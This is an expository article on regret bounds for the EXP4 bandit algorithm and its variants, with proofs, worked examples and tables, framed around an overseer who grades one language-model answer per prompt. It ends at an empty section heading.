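# Regret against a finite class of candidate policies: EXP4 and guarantees for overseeing language models

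## Regret, candidate policies and what an overseer sees

Online learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm makes a long series of decisions and learns from the outcome of each one before it makes the next. In one standard problem, the algorithm has several advisers, nobody knows beforehand which is best, and the algorithm must do nearly as well over the whole series as the best adviser would have done alone. Someone who oversees language models can face the same problem. They have a stream of prompts and a few models, or a few versions of one model, and they can grade an answer they have seen but not every answer the models might have written. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) presents the classic algorithm for this situation, EXP4, which combines two simpler algorithms, Hedge and EXP3.

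### One round

The process runs for T rounds, and each round has four steps.

1. A prompt arrives.
2. Each of N candidate policies proposes a probability distribution over the possible answers.
3. The learner (the algorithm that combines the candidates) gives one answer.
4. The overseer, a person or an automated grader, returns a loss for that answer: a number from 0 for a good answer to 1 for a bad one.

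A candidate policy is any rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over answers. A language model is such a rule, since it produces each possible answer with some probability. The bandit literature calls the candidates "experts", the prompt a "context" and the answer an "action" or "arm". There are K possible actions, and when an action is a whole written answer, K is enormous.

Regret compares the learner with candidate policies because a comparison with single answers would make little sense. McMahan and Feldman (2012), in *Contextual Bandits*, explain this with search advertising. Over millions of different queries, it is useless to compare an algorithm with the single advertisement that would have been best for all of them. Running a separate learner for each query is not much better, because someone must then decide whether "flower shop" and "rose shop" are the same query.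 A policy that maps queries to advertisements avoids both problems. They also place no condition on where the candidates' proposals come from. A candidate can be a neural network, a hand-written rule or a person, and it can change from round to round.

Auer and colleagues also make no statistical assumptions about the losses, which only have to lie between 0 and 1. The bounds below therefore hold even if the prompts get harder, change subject or arrive in the worst possible order.

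### Regret

In any one round, the loss of a candidate is the average loss of the answers it might have given, weighted by the probability it assigned to each. Write q(a) for the probability that the candidate gives to answer a, and ℓ(a) for the loss of that answer. The candidate's loss is then the sum of q(a)·ℓ(a) over all answers. Adding this up over the T rounds gives the candidate's total. The regret R is the learner's total loss minus the smallest of the N candidates' totals:

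R = (total loss of the learner) − (total loss of the best single candidate).

Suppose a learner chooses among N = 8 candidate language models over T = 100,000 judged answers, and the best of the eight would have had a total loss of 20,000, or 0.2 per answer. A learner with a regret of 1,000 has a total loss of 21,000, or 0.21 per answer. Regret can also be negative, because the benchmark is a single candidate used for all the rounds. A learner that happens to use one model on the prompts it handles well and another on the rest can have a lower total loss than any single candidate.

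Expected regret is the learner's expected shortfall against whichever candidate does best on the losses that actually occur. Pseudo-regret instead compares the learner with the candidate whose total loss is lowest on average, which is an easier standard to meet. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) note in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that a bound on pseudo-regret also holds for expected regret if the losses do not depend on the learner's earlier choices.

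### What the overseer sees

The smallest achievable regret depends on how much the learner finds out after each round. Under full-information feedback, it finds out what loss every candidate would have had. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a stock market investor, who can look up how every share did and work out what any other portfolio would have earned. Under bandit feedback, the learner finds out only the loss of the action it took. Seldin's example is a doctor who gives a patient one treatment and never learns what a different one would have done for that patient. The term comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine, because a gambler in front of a row of them sees only what the machine they played pays out.

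With full information on eight models, an overseer has to grade an answer from each model on every prompt, which adds up to 800,000 verdicts over the 100,000 rounds. With bandit feedback, the overseer grades one answer per prompt, or 100,000 in total. But the learner then faces a tradeoff that it doesn't face with full information. If it sticks with the model that looks best so far, it gets no further evidence about the other seven, and if it keeps trying them, it keeps giving worse answers while it finds out.

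### Hedge

With full information, the obvious method is to follow the leader, which means using whichever candidate has the lowest total loss so far. Kandasamy, in *Online learning*, gives a sequence of losses for two candidates that shows how badly this can fail. The first round puts one candidate slightly ahead. In each later round, the current leader has a loss of 1 and the other candidate has a loss of 0. Over T rounds, following the leader gives a total loss of at least T − 1, while the better candidate's total is at most T/2. Over 100,000 rounds, the regret is therefore at least 49,999. For every deterministic rule, some sequence of losses produces similarly large regret, so the learner has to randomise.

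Hedge, also known as exponential weights, chooses a candidate at random, favoring those with lower total loss, instead of always choosing the one with the lowest. In each round, it draws a candidate with probability proportional to its weight, exp(−ηL), where L is the candidate's total loss so far and η is a small positive number called the learning rate. It gives that candidate's answer, then observes the losses of all N candidates and adds them to their totals.

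For the running example, the right learning rate is √(8 ln N / T), or about 0.013. All eight models start with a weight of 1/8. A model whose total is 100 above the leader's has about 28% of the leader's weight, and one whose total is 500 above has about 1/600 of it. No single round changes the weights by much, so a bad model loses its weight gradually.

The expected regret of Hedge is at most

√(T ln N / 2),

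which for T = 100,000 and N = 8 is about 322, or 0.3% of rounds. Since no loss exceeds 1, this is at most the damage of 322 entirely bad answers in place of perfect ones.

The two factors have separate origins, which are easier to see before one chooses the learning rate η. Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc, 2015) give the bound as (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The first term comes from not knowing at the start which candidate is best. The best candidate begins with only 1/N of the weight, and the learner has to shift the rest to it. Because the updates multiply the weights, the time this takes grows with the logarithm of N, so doubling the number of candidates adds only a fixed amount. The second term adds a small amount in every round because the learner responds to losses that may be noise. Raising the learning rate shrinks the first term and increases the second. Their sum is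 smallest when they are equal, at about 161 each in the running example, and choosing the learning rate that makes them equal produces the square root.

The logarithm makes large classes cheap. With 8,000 candidates in place of eight, Hedge's bound rises from 322 to about 670.

The √T in the regret bound comes from luck, and no algorithm can remove it. Suppose each candidate's loss in each round is an independent fair coin toss, 0 or 1. Every learner then has an expected total loss of T/2. The best candidate in hindsight has a lower expected total, because it is chosen as the lowest of several random totals. With eight candidates and 100,000 rounds, its total is about 225 below T/2 on average. The expected regret is therefore about 225 for any algorithm, even though there is nothing to learn and the pseudo-regret is zero. Seldin shows that as the number of candidates N and the number of rounds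 T grow, this gap approaches √(T ln N / 2), which is exactly Hedge's bound.

The average regret per answer is the total regret divided by T, and its bound shrinks as 1/√T. With four times as many rounds, the bound on the total doubles, so the bound per round halves.

### EXP3

When the overseer grades only one answer per round, Hedge cannot run unmodified because seven of the eight losses it needs are missing. EXP3 ("exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation") estimates the missing losses. The simplest way to use it here is to treat each candidate as one arm of the bandit. The learner draws a candidate according to the current weights, draws an answer from that candidate's distribution, and receives a loss. It estimates the candidate's loss by dividing the received loss by the probability of drawing that candidate, and it sets every other candidate's estimate to zero for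 the round. It then puts each candidate's total estimated loss into the same exponential formula as in Hedge.

Dividing the loss by the probability of drawing that model is called importance weighting. Suppose that all eight models still have probability 1/8 and that the answer drawn from the third has a loss of 0.5. The third model's estimated loss is then 0.5 divided by 1/8, or 4, which is far too high. The other 7/8 of the time, a different model is drawn and the third model's estimate is 0, which is too low. The average over the draw is exactly 0.5, the true loss.

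Run like this, EXP3 has an expected regret of at most

√(2TN ln N).

McMahan and Feldman state this bound for the case where the arms are advisers. In the running example, it is about 1,824, or 1.8% of rounds. The constant is √2 in the modern analysis, down from 2.63 in Auer and colleagues' work. With the older constant, the bound would be about 3,400.

T and ln N appear for the same reasons as before, and the new factor N arises because the losses of the candidates that weren't chosen are missing. A candidate with a probability of 0.01 gets an estimated loss of 100 on the rare occasions when it is chosen and its answer is entirely bad, which makes the totals jump. Seldin measures this by squaring the losses and averaging them over the candidates by weight. That average is at most 1 in each round with the true losses, but its expected value can be as large as N with the estimates. To keep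 the weights steady, EXP3 needs a lower learning rate than Hedge (about 0.0023 against 0.013 in the running example), so it takes longer to move away from a bad model.

EXP3's bound is 5.7 times Hedge's. The missing feedback accounts for a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The other factor of 2 comes from the proofs, because Hedge's proof can use a sharper argument that relies on true losses staying between 0 and 1. That argument does not carry over to EXP3's loss estimates, which can be arbitrarily large.

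| | Feedback per round | Bound on expected regret | 8 candidates | 8,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | loss of every candidate | √(T ln N / 2) | 322 | 670 |
| EXP3, one arm per candidate | loss of the answer given | √(2TN ln N) | 1,824 | 119,915 |

The last column is the reason to look for something better. Regret cannot reach 119,915 in 100,000 rounds, so the bound gives no guarantee.

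Both learning rates depend on T, which an overseer may not know in advance. For EXP3, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that a learning rate that decreases over the rounds avoids this problem and raises the bound by only a factor of √2, to about 2,580 in the running example.

No algorithm can remove the factor N if the candidates are unrelated arms. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that for any algorithm which sees only the loss of the arm it chose, there are losses that force a regret of at least √(TN)/20. The evidence is too thin to do better. With eight arms and 100,000 rounds, some arm gets at most 12,500 trials, too few to tell reliably whether it fails half the time or slightly less. The constant is small, so the theorem guarantees a regret of only at least about 45 in this case, but the bound does grow with √N.

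Candidate policies are usually related, but EXP3 makes no use of what they have in common. McMahan and Feldman illustrate this with one round of the advertising example. Two of four advisers pick the same florist's advertisement, and the other two pick a different one. The algorithm draws the first adviser and shows its advertisement, and nobody clicks. EXP3 assigns the loss only to the first adviser, although the second picked the same advertisement and the outcome is equally good evidence about both. Eight language models that answer the same prompt may overlap in the same way, and a learner that can read their distributions has more information than one loss and the name of one model.

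Two questions follow for an overseer. When can a learner's regret bound depend on N only through its logarithm, as Hedge's does, while the overseer still grades only one answer per round? And how useful is it to know that the answers were nearly as good as those of the best of eight models, if nobody has shown that any of the eight is good?

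## How EXP4 works and why its bound holds

Mansour and Vardi (2011), in *Multiarmed Bandit in the Adversarial Model*, imagine 1,000 weather forecasters who advise someone every morning on whether to take an umbrella. If EXP3 treats each forecaster as an arm, its regret bound is about 37,200 over 100,000 mornings. But there are only two possible actions, so at least half of the forecasters give the same advice on any morning.

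A simple way to use this is to divide the rounds into blocks. In each block, the learner tries every action once, each in a randomly chosen round, and follows Hedge in the remaining rounds. At the end of the block, it updates Hedge with the results of those trials. Mansour and Vardi show that this method's regret depends on N only through its logarithm. However, the regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T, because the learner ignores what it has learned whenever it runs a trial.

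EXP4 ("exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation using expert advice") needs no separate trials. It learns about all the candidates from every answer it gives, and its expected regret is at most

√(2TK ln N),

where K is the number of possible actions. For the forecasters, that is about 1,660.

### The algorithm

EXP4 keeps a weight wᵢ for each candidate i. The weights add up to 1 and start out equal. Candidate i gives answer a probability qᵢ(a). Each round goes as follows.

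1. The learner mixes the candidates' distributions by weight, so that answer a gets probability p(a) = Σᵢ wᵢqᵢ(a).
2. It draws an answer a from this mixture, and the overseer returns the loss ℓ(a).
3. It divides the loss by the mixed probability, which gives ℓ(a)/p(a) as the estimated loss of that answer. The estimate for every other answer is zero.
4. It charges each candidate in proportion to the probability that candidate gave to the answer: ŷᵢ = qᵢ(a)·ℓ(a)/p(a).
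5. It multiplies each weight by exp(−ηŷᵢ), where η is the learning rate, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

The learner can carry out the first two steps as EXP3 does, by picking a candidate at random according to the weights and then drawing an answer from it. The two algorithms differ only in how they assign the loss. EXP4 divides the loss by the answer's total probability across all candidates, and assigns loss to every candidate that might have given that answer, not only the one picked.

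After the draw, the learner therefore needs only the probability that each candidate gave to the answer the overseer judged, and it never has to list all K answers. A language model can compute this probability for a text that another model wrote by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the text's successive tokens.

EXP4 mixes the candidates' recommendations by weight, and this matters for its regret. *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues, 2011) describes a learner that instead keeps a list of candidates it can't yet rule out and chooses evenly among all the actions that any candidate on the list recommends. Suppose there are two actions, one always good and one always bad. In each round, one candidate picked at random recommends the bad action and all the others recommend the good one. Every candidate does well overall,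 so all of them stay on the list, and the learner takes the bad action half the time, which makes its regret close to T/2. With N equally weighted candidates, EXP4 would take the bad action with probability 1/N.

### One round worked out

Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C, and four candidates with a weight of 1/4 each. Two candidates recommend A, one recommends B, and one gives A and C a probability of one half each. The mixture gives A a probability of 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.625, B 0.25 and C 0.125.

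The learner draws A, and the overseer returns a loss of 1. The estimated loss of A is 1/0.625, or 1.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change like this:

| Candidate | Advice | Weight before | Estimated loss | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.250 | 1.6 | 0.235 |
| 2 | A | 0.250 | 1.6 | 0.235 |
| 3 | B | 0.250 | 0 | 0.276 |
| 4 | half A, half C | 0.250 | 0.8 | 0.254 |

EXP3 would have updated the weights differently after the same verdict. If the learner had picked candidate 1 and given its answer, EXP3 would have assigned candidate 1 an estimated loss of 4 and the other three an estimated loss of zero. Candidate 1's weight would have dropped to 0.183 and candidate 2's would have risen to 0.272, even though both gave the same advice.

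Candidate 3 gains weight even though nobody has judged B, because importance weighting assigns zero loss in that round to any answer the learner didn't give. If the overseer finds no fault with the answer the learner gave, no weights change, so this version of EXP4 learns only from answers the overseer finds some fault with.

The estimates are still right on average, even for a candidate that divides its probability between answers, like the fourth. Suppose the true losses of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0.4. The fourth candidate's true loss is the average of 1 and 0.4, or 0.7. Its estimated loss is 0.8 if the learner draws A, zero if it draws B, and 0.5 × 0.4/0.125 = 1.6 if it draws C. The average of these estimates, weighted by the probability of each draw, is 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 1.6 = 0.7.

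### Proof of the bound

The proof compares the learner with an arbitrary candidate k. Write Ŷₖ for the sum of k's estimated losses over the T rounds.

**The estimates are right on average.** The learner draws answer a with probability p(a) and estimates candidate k's loss as ŷₖ = qₖ(a)·ℓ(a)/p(a). Averaging over the draw cancels p(a) and leaves Σₐ qₖ(a)·ℓ(a), which is candidate k's true loss. The division is always possible because weights shrink but never reach zero, so any answer that some candidate might give has a positive probability in the mixture.

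**The Hedge inequality.** EXP4 runs Hedge on the estimated losses, so the analysis of Hedge applies to it. Before rescaling, each candidate's weight is exp(−η × its estimated total loss so far). Let W be the sum of these weights over all N candidates. At the start, every weight is 1, so W is N. At the end, W is at least exp(−ηŶₖ), because this is candidate k's weight and the other weights are positive.

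In each round, the update multiplies W by Σᵢ wᵢexp(−ηŷᵢ). Since exp(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2 for every x ≥ 0, this factor is at most

1 − η Σᵢ wᵢŷᵢ + (η²/2) Σᵢ wᵢŷᵢ².

One now takes logarithms, uses the fact that ln(1 + x) is at most x, and adds up the rounds. Comparing the result with the starting value and the lower limit on the final value of W gives

Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢŷᵢ − Ŷₖ ≤ (ln N)/η + (η/2) Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢŷᵢ².

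**The left side is the regret in expectation.** In any one round, Σᵢ wᵢŷᵢ equals Σᵢ wᵢqᵢ(a) times ℓ(a)/p(a). Since Σᵢ wᵢqᵢ(a) is p(a) by definition, the result is ℓ(a), the loss the learner received. In the worked round, 0.25 × (1.6 + 1.6 + 0 + 0.8) = 1. Ŷₖ equals k's true total loss on average, so the expected value of the left side is the learner's expected regret against candidate k.

**The variance term.** What remains is to limit Σᵢ wᵢŷᵢ², the weighted average of the squared estimates. This is where EXP3 pays a factor of N. For EXP4, answer a contributes

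p(a) · Σᵢ wᵢqᵢ(a)²ℓ(a)²/p(a)²

to the expected value. The squared loss is at most 1, and one p(a) cancels. Now let m(a) be the highest probability that any candidate gives to answer a, and replace one of the two factors qᵢ(a) by m(a). This can only make the expression larger, and what is left is m(a)·Σᵢ wᵢqᵢ(a)/p(a), which is simply m(a).

The expected square in a round is therefore at most the effective number of actions, S, which is the sum of m(a) over all answers. S is at most K because no probability exceeds 1. In the worked round, S is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. If all three answers had a loss of 1, the expected square would be 2.4 with EXP4 and 4 with EXP3.

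Large estimates do no more harm than this because they are rare. An answer with a probability of 0.001 can produce an estimate of 1,000, whose square is a million. But the learner gives that answer only once in a thousand rounds on average, and the candidates that recommend it must have little weight because its probability is so low.

**The learning rate.** Together, these steps limit the expected regret to

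(ln N)/η + ηTK/2.

The two terms are equal when η = √(2 ln N / (TK)), and their sum is then √(2TK ln N). Strictly, this sum bounds pseudo-regret, but it also bounds expected regret when the losses do not depend on the learner's earlier choices.

Suppose the eight models of the running example answer 100,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. EXP4's regret bound is then about 1,290, against 1,824 for EXP3. With 8,000 candidates, EXP4's bound rises only to about 2,680, while EXP3's gives no guarantee. McMahan and Streeter, in *Tighter Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, call EXP4's bound attractive when there are few actions and many experts, and poor in the opposite case. The intermediate result that replaces K with S is less sensitive to the number of actions, since S never exceeds K or N. If the candidates are free to disagree about everything, no algorithm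 can entirely avoid a dependence on K.

Another example from Beygelzimer and colleagues shows why the logarithm is possible. One of more than 2T candidates always recommends a good action, and the rest recommend bad ones. The learner again keeps a list of candidates it can't rule out, but this time it follows one of them at random in each round. It has a better than even chance of never picking the good one. In that case it sees only bad outcomes, has no grounds for preferring any candidate, and its regret is T.

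Suppose EXP4 runs for 100,000 rounds with two actions and 200,001 candidates, only one of which recommends the good action. At first, EXP4 takes the bad action nearly every time. But each loss lowers the weights of all 200,000 bad candidates at once, so the good candidate gains on them even before EXP4 has tried its advice. With the learning rate η from the proof, about 0.011, the good candidate has half of the total weight after about 1,100 rounds, which is (ln N)/η, the first term of the bound.

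### The original version

The proof above is the modern one. Auer and colleagues stated EXP4 for rewards instead of losses, and their learner also ignores its candidates and picks an action uniformly at random in a fraction γ of the rounds. They prove that the expected regret is at most (e − 1)γG + (K ln N)/γ, where G is the total reward of the best candidate. With the best choice of γ, this bound has the same form as the modern one, but the constant is 2.63 instead of √2 and G replaces T. Using G helps mainly when even the best candidate earns little, as with advertisements that hardly anyone clicks on.

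The learner needs the random actions because rewards raise the weights. The corresponding inequality for exp(x) holds only if x is at most 1, so the learner gives every action a minimum probability to keep the estimates from getting too large. For losses, the inequality holds however large the estimate is. The original proof also requires one candidate that always chooses uniformly at random, so that the best candidate earns at least as much as the average action.

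In the multiple-choice example, the original EXP4 would answer about 700 of the 100,000 questions at random, which may be tolerable. But when the actions are whole written answers, a uniformly random one is gibberish, so the version with losses suits language models much better.

The conference paper *Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995) introduced EXP4 with a regret bound of order T^(2/3)(K ln N)^(1/3). Its proof used only the largest value an estimate could reach. The 2002 journal version improved the rate to √T by averaging the squares of the estimates, as in the variance step above, which accounts for how rarely large estimates occur.

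### Unequal starting weights

An overseer often has some reason to trust one candidate more than another before the first round, and can build this into the starting weights. The number of candidates enters the proof in only one place, where the final value of W is compared with its starting value. With equal weights, candidate k starts with a share of 1/N, and the comparison costs ln N. If it starts with a share of πₖ instead, the cost is ln(1/πₖ), and the expected regret against candidate k is at most

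ln(1/πₖ)/η + ηTK/2.

Suppose an overseer has 8,000 candidates for the multiple-choice task and has audited eight of them. The overseer splits half of the starting weight among those eight and the other half among the rest, but keeps the learning rate used for equal weights. If the best candidate is one of the eight, the bound falls from about 2,680 to about 1,750. If it is one of the other 7,992, the bound rises only to about 2,790, because halving a candidate's starting weight adds just ln 2 to the logarithm in the bound.

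No evidence can raise a starting weight of zero. The bound takes the simple form √(2TK ln(1/πₖ)) only if the learning rate matches the starting weight of the best candidate, which the overseer doesn't know in advance.

### Bad runs

A bound on expected regret limits only the average over the learner's random draws, but an overseer gets one run. An expected regret of 1,290, for example, is compatible with a 2% chance of a regret of 50,000 and a regret of about 300 otherwise.

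The importance-weighted estimates make such runs a real possibility. Suppose the best candidate has done badly by chance, and the answer it recommends now has a probability of only 0.001. If the learner draws that answer and its loss is 1, the estimated loss is 1,000. With the learning rate of about 0.0032 for eight candidates and four options, this single estimate divides the candidate's weight by about 25. The learner then gives the candidate's answers even less often and may take a very long time to correct the mistake.

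Auer and colleagues calculate that the variance of EXP3's total reward can be about T^(3/2), ignoring factors of K, so the regret in a single run might be as large as T^(3/4). For 100,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is about 5,600, while √T is about 316. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that EXP4 has the same problem, so a bound of order √T does not hold for it with high probability. Their modified algorithm, EXP4.P, fixes this.

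EXP4.P works with rewards and gives every action a probability of at least √(ln N / (KT)). It also adds a bonus to each candidate's estimated reward, based on how uncertain the estimate is. The bonus is proportional to the sum of qᵢ(a)/p(a) over all actions, which is large for candidates that recommend actions the learner rarely takes. In the worked round, the sum would be 1.6 for candidates 1 and 2, 4 for candidate 3, and 4.8 for candidate 4, the only one that might answer C. With probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's true total reward is above its estimate with the bonus included. The learner is then unlikely to dismiss a good candidate because of a few unlucky draws.

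For any δ chosen in advance, the regret of EXP4.P is at most

6√(KT ln(N/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that ln(N/δ) is at most KT, which is nearly always true, and that one of the candidates chooses uniformly at random.

Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, gets a better bound with a smaller change. His algorithm, EXP4-IX (for "implicit exploration"), is EXP4 with losses, but it estimates the loss of the chosen answer as ℓ(a)/(p(a) + γ) instead of ℓ(a)/p(a), where γ is a small positive number. With a γ of 0.05, the estimate for A in the worked round would be 1.48 instead of 1.6. If the learner had drawn C with a loss of 1, the estimate would have been 5.7 instead of 8. The change lowers the estimate most for answers the learner rarely draws, and no estimate can exceed 1/γ.

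The estimates are now too low on average, especially for answers the learner seldom gives. This bias slightly favors those answers, so the learner keeps trying them without needing minimum probabilities. The learner also needs no bonus, which would be impossible to compute exactly for written answers because it is a sum over every possible text.

Neu's proof limits how far a candidate's estimated total loss can rise above its true total, so a good candidate is unlikely to look bad by chance. Dividing by p(a) + γ makes the estimate at most ln(1 + 2γℓ(a)/p(a))/(2γ). Multiplying the estimate by 2γ and taking the exponential removes the logarithm, and the average over the draw is then at most 1 plus 2γ times the true loss, which is at most exp(2γ × true loss). Therefore exp(2γ × (estimated total − true total)) has an expected value of at most 1, however many rounds there are. A nonnegative quantity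 with an average of at most 1 exceeds N/δ with probability at most δ/N. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated total of every one of the N candidates is at most ln(N/δ)/(2γ) above its true total.

With η = 2γ = √(2 ln N / (KT)), the regret of EXP4-IX is at most

2√(2KT ln N) + (√(2KT / ln N) + 1) · ln(2/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the same learning rate as in the proof for EXP4, and the leading term is twice EXP4's bound. The algorithm doesn't use δ, so the statement holds for every level of confidence at once. If the overseer fixes δ beforehand and tunes the algorithm to it, Neu gives the bound 2√(2TK ln(N/δ)), which replaces the constant 6 in the bound for EXP4.P with about 2.83.

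The following table gives the bounds for eight models, 100,000 four-option questions and δ = 0.01. The EXP4.P figure includes a ninth candidate, which chooses uniformly at random.

| Algorithm | Guarantee | Bound on regret | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP4 | on average | √(2TK ln N) | 1,290 |
| EXP4.P | in 99% of runs | 6√(KT ln(N/δ)) | 9,897 |
| EXP4-IX, same settings for every δ | in 99% of runs | 2√(2KT ln N) + (√(2KT / ln N) + 1) ln(2/δ) | 5,871 |
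| EXP4-IX, tuned to δ | in 99% of runs | 2√(2TK ln(N/δ)) | 4,625 |

An overseer who wants 99% confidence must therefore accept a regret bound of about 4.6% of rounds instead of 1.3%. These are worst-case figures, and actual regret may be far lower. The bounds in both high-probability theorems also depend on K itself, not the effective number of actions.

Neu tested implicit exploration on a problem with ten arms and a million rounds, using EXP3 and its variants rather than EXP4. Nine arms kept the same average loss throughout, while the tenth started as the worst and became the best halfway through. Over 50 runs and a wide range of learning rates, the version with implicit exploration did much better than EXP3.P, an older high-probability version with forced exploration. It was also much more robust to the change halfway through than plain EXP3.

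Beygelzimer and colleagues tested EXP4.P on news recommendation, using records of 41 million visits to the Yahoo! front page in May 2009. The actions were the roughly 21 articles available at each visit. Each candidate policy assigned one article to each of five groups of users, so there were about four million candidates. They compared EXP4.P with EXP4 and with an ε-greedy method, which mostly uses the policy that looks best so far and occasionally explores at random. Each method learned on one part of the traffic, and they separately measured how well its learned policy did on the rest. The figures are click rates relative to choosing articles at random.

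| | EXP4.P | EXP4 | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| While learning | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Learned policy, used on other visitors | 1.65 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

EXP4.P explored the most and ended up with the best policy. But regret depends on the results obtained while learning, and by that measure EXP4.P did worst, at 5% better than random choice. The simpler ε-greedy method did best, although its known worst-case bound grows as T^(2/3). An algorithm with a better guarantee can evidently have more regret on a particular problem, because it uses some rounds to guard against loss sequences that don't occur.

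## Why the number of possible answers still matters

EXP4's bound, √(2TK ln N), still grows with the number of actions, K, because the logarithm of the number of candidates, ln N, multiplies K rather than replacing it. Outside the logarithm, EXP4's bound has K where EXP3's has N, and this exchange doesn't help when there are more actions than candidates.

The table below gives the bounds for N = 1,000 candidates. The last column shows how many rounds it takes for the bound to fall to 5% of the number of rounds played.

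| | Bound on expected regret | Value for T = 100,000 | Rounds needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge, which sees every candidate's loss | √(T ln N / 2) | 588 | 1,400 |
| EXP4, two possible actions | √(2TK ln N) | 1,662 | 11,000 |
| EXP4, 100 possible actions | √(2TK ln N) | 11,754 | 550,000 |
| EXP3, one arm per candidate | √(2TN ln N) | 37,169 | 5.5 million |

With about 7,200 actions, the bound √(2TK ln N) reaches 100,000, the largest regret possible in 100,000 rounds. Replacing K with the effective number of actions, S, gives a bound that can still be as large as EXP3's 37,169.

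### The best possible rate

No cleverer algorithm can remove the factor K. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, settled this in November 2025. They determined the minimax regret, which is the smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee whatever the losses and the advice turn out to be. Up to a constant factor, it is

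√(TK ln(N/K)) when there are at least as many candidates as actions, and

√(TN) when there are fewer.

(If N is close to K, one has to add 1 to the logarithm, which would otherwise vanish.)

The upper bound in this result comes from an earlier algorithm, which Satyen Kale published in 2014 for a harder problem where the learner may consult only some of the candidates in each round. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof for the ordinary problem. The algorithm estimates losses exactly as EXP4 does but converts them into weights with a different formula. When N is at most K, a candidate with estimated total loss L gets weight 1/(c + ηL)², where the learner chooses c in each round so that the weights add up to 1. A candidate that falls behind therefore loses weight more slowly than under EXP4's exponential formula,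 so the learner keeps trying it more often.

This changes both terms of the bound. The term for not knowing at the start which candidate is best rises from (ln N)/η to 2√N/η, while the variance term falls from ηTN/2 to ηT√N. With the best learning rate, the sum is 2√(2TN), which has no logarithm. For 1,000 candidates and 100,000 rounds, the bound is 28,284 instead of 37,169. With 54 candidates or fewer, the older bound is smaller because its constant factor is smaller.

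It took longer to prove that no algorithm can beat this rate. Until 2016, the best lower bound was the sum of two known ones, √(TK) for a bandit with K arms and √(T ln N) for Hedge's problem. Seldin and Lugosi then proved a lower bound of order √(TK ln N / ln K) and conjectured that it was the true rate. In 2024, Ito raised the lower bound to √(TK ln(N/K)), but only for learners whose choice in a round does not depend on that round's advice.

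Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved a lower bound with the same rate under slightly stronger restrictions. Their learner picks a candidate before it sees any advice, and the environment draws an action from that candidate's distribution. The learner then sees the distributions of only those candidates that might have taken that action. EXP4 can run under these conditions because it needs only those distributions to compute its estimates, so the lower bound already applied to EXP4. The remaining question was whether a learner that sees all the advice first could do better. Chase and colleagues showed that it can't, which also refuted Seldin and Lugosi's conjecture.

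The next table shows how much these results differ for 100 actions and a million candidates, leaving out all constants.

| Lower bound | Learners it covers | Order | Multiple of √T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | all | √T(√K + √(ln N)) | 13.7 |
| Seldin and Lugosi, 2016 | all | √(TK ln N / ln K) | 17.3 |
| Ito, 2024; Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues | restricted | √(TK ln(N/K)) | 30.3 |
| Chase and colleagues | all | √(TK ln(N/K)) | 30.3 |

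EXP4's bound in this case, again without its constant, is 37.2√T. EXP4 was therefore already close to the best possible rate when there are many more candidates than actions.

### Testing one batch at a time

The proof by Chase and colleagues uses a case where evidence about some candidates is no evidence about the rest. With 21 possible answers and 1,001 candidates, for example, one answer and one candidate are there only for technical reasons. The other 1,000 candidates form ten batches of 100, and each batch has two answers that no other batch recommends.

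In every round, exactly one answer in each pair is right. All candidates but one choose between their batch's two answers by tossing a coin, so they are right half the time. The remaining candidate, in one of the batches, is right with probability 1/2 + ε. The learner has to find that batch to keep its regret low.

When the learner gives one of a batch's two answers, the verdict also shows whether the other answer was right. The learner then has full information about the 100 candidates in that batch, but it has learned nothing about the other nine batches.

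Finding out whether a batch of n candidates contains one that is better by about ε per round takes about (ln n)/ε² trials of that batch. Telling a coin with a bias of about ε from a fair one takes about 1/ε² tosses, and the factor of ln n arises because the luckiest of n fair coins also looks biased for a while. Testing k batches separately therefore takes about k(ln n)/ε² rounds, during which the learner does worse than the best candidate by about ε per round.

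Regret is largest when ε is just small enough that the search takes up the whole series. That value is about ε = √(k ln n / T), and the regret is then of order εT, or √(Tk ln n). Since k is about K/2 and n is about 2N/K, the regret is of order √(TK ln(N/K)). In the example with ten batches and 100,000 rounds, ε is about 0.021. The best candidate is right 52.1% of the time, and a learner that never finds that candidate's batch has a regret of roughly 2,100.

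An unrestricted learner sees the advice of all ten batches in every round, and the proof has to show that this doesn't help. Chase and colleagues keep each batch's advice fixed until the learner next gives one of that batch's answers, then draw new advice for that batch. Within each batch, the learner therefore faces the same problem it would face if the other batches did not exist.

This device makes the advice depend on the learner's earlier choices. Chase and colleagues conjecture that the same rate holds when all advice and losses are fixed in advance, but they have not proved it. Seldin and Lugosi's result covers that case, so K matters there too, and only the exact logarithmic factor is open.

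The theorem also gives little information about the actual amount of regret, though it establishes how regret must grow with K, N and T. Its constant is 1/100,000, so in the example it guarantees a regret of only about 0.015, less than one bad answer. Seldin notes that bounds that match as closely as Hedge's are extremely rare.

### Whole answers as actions

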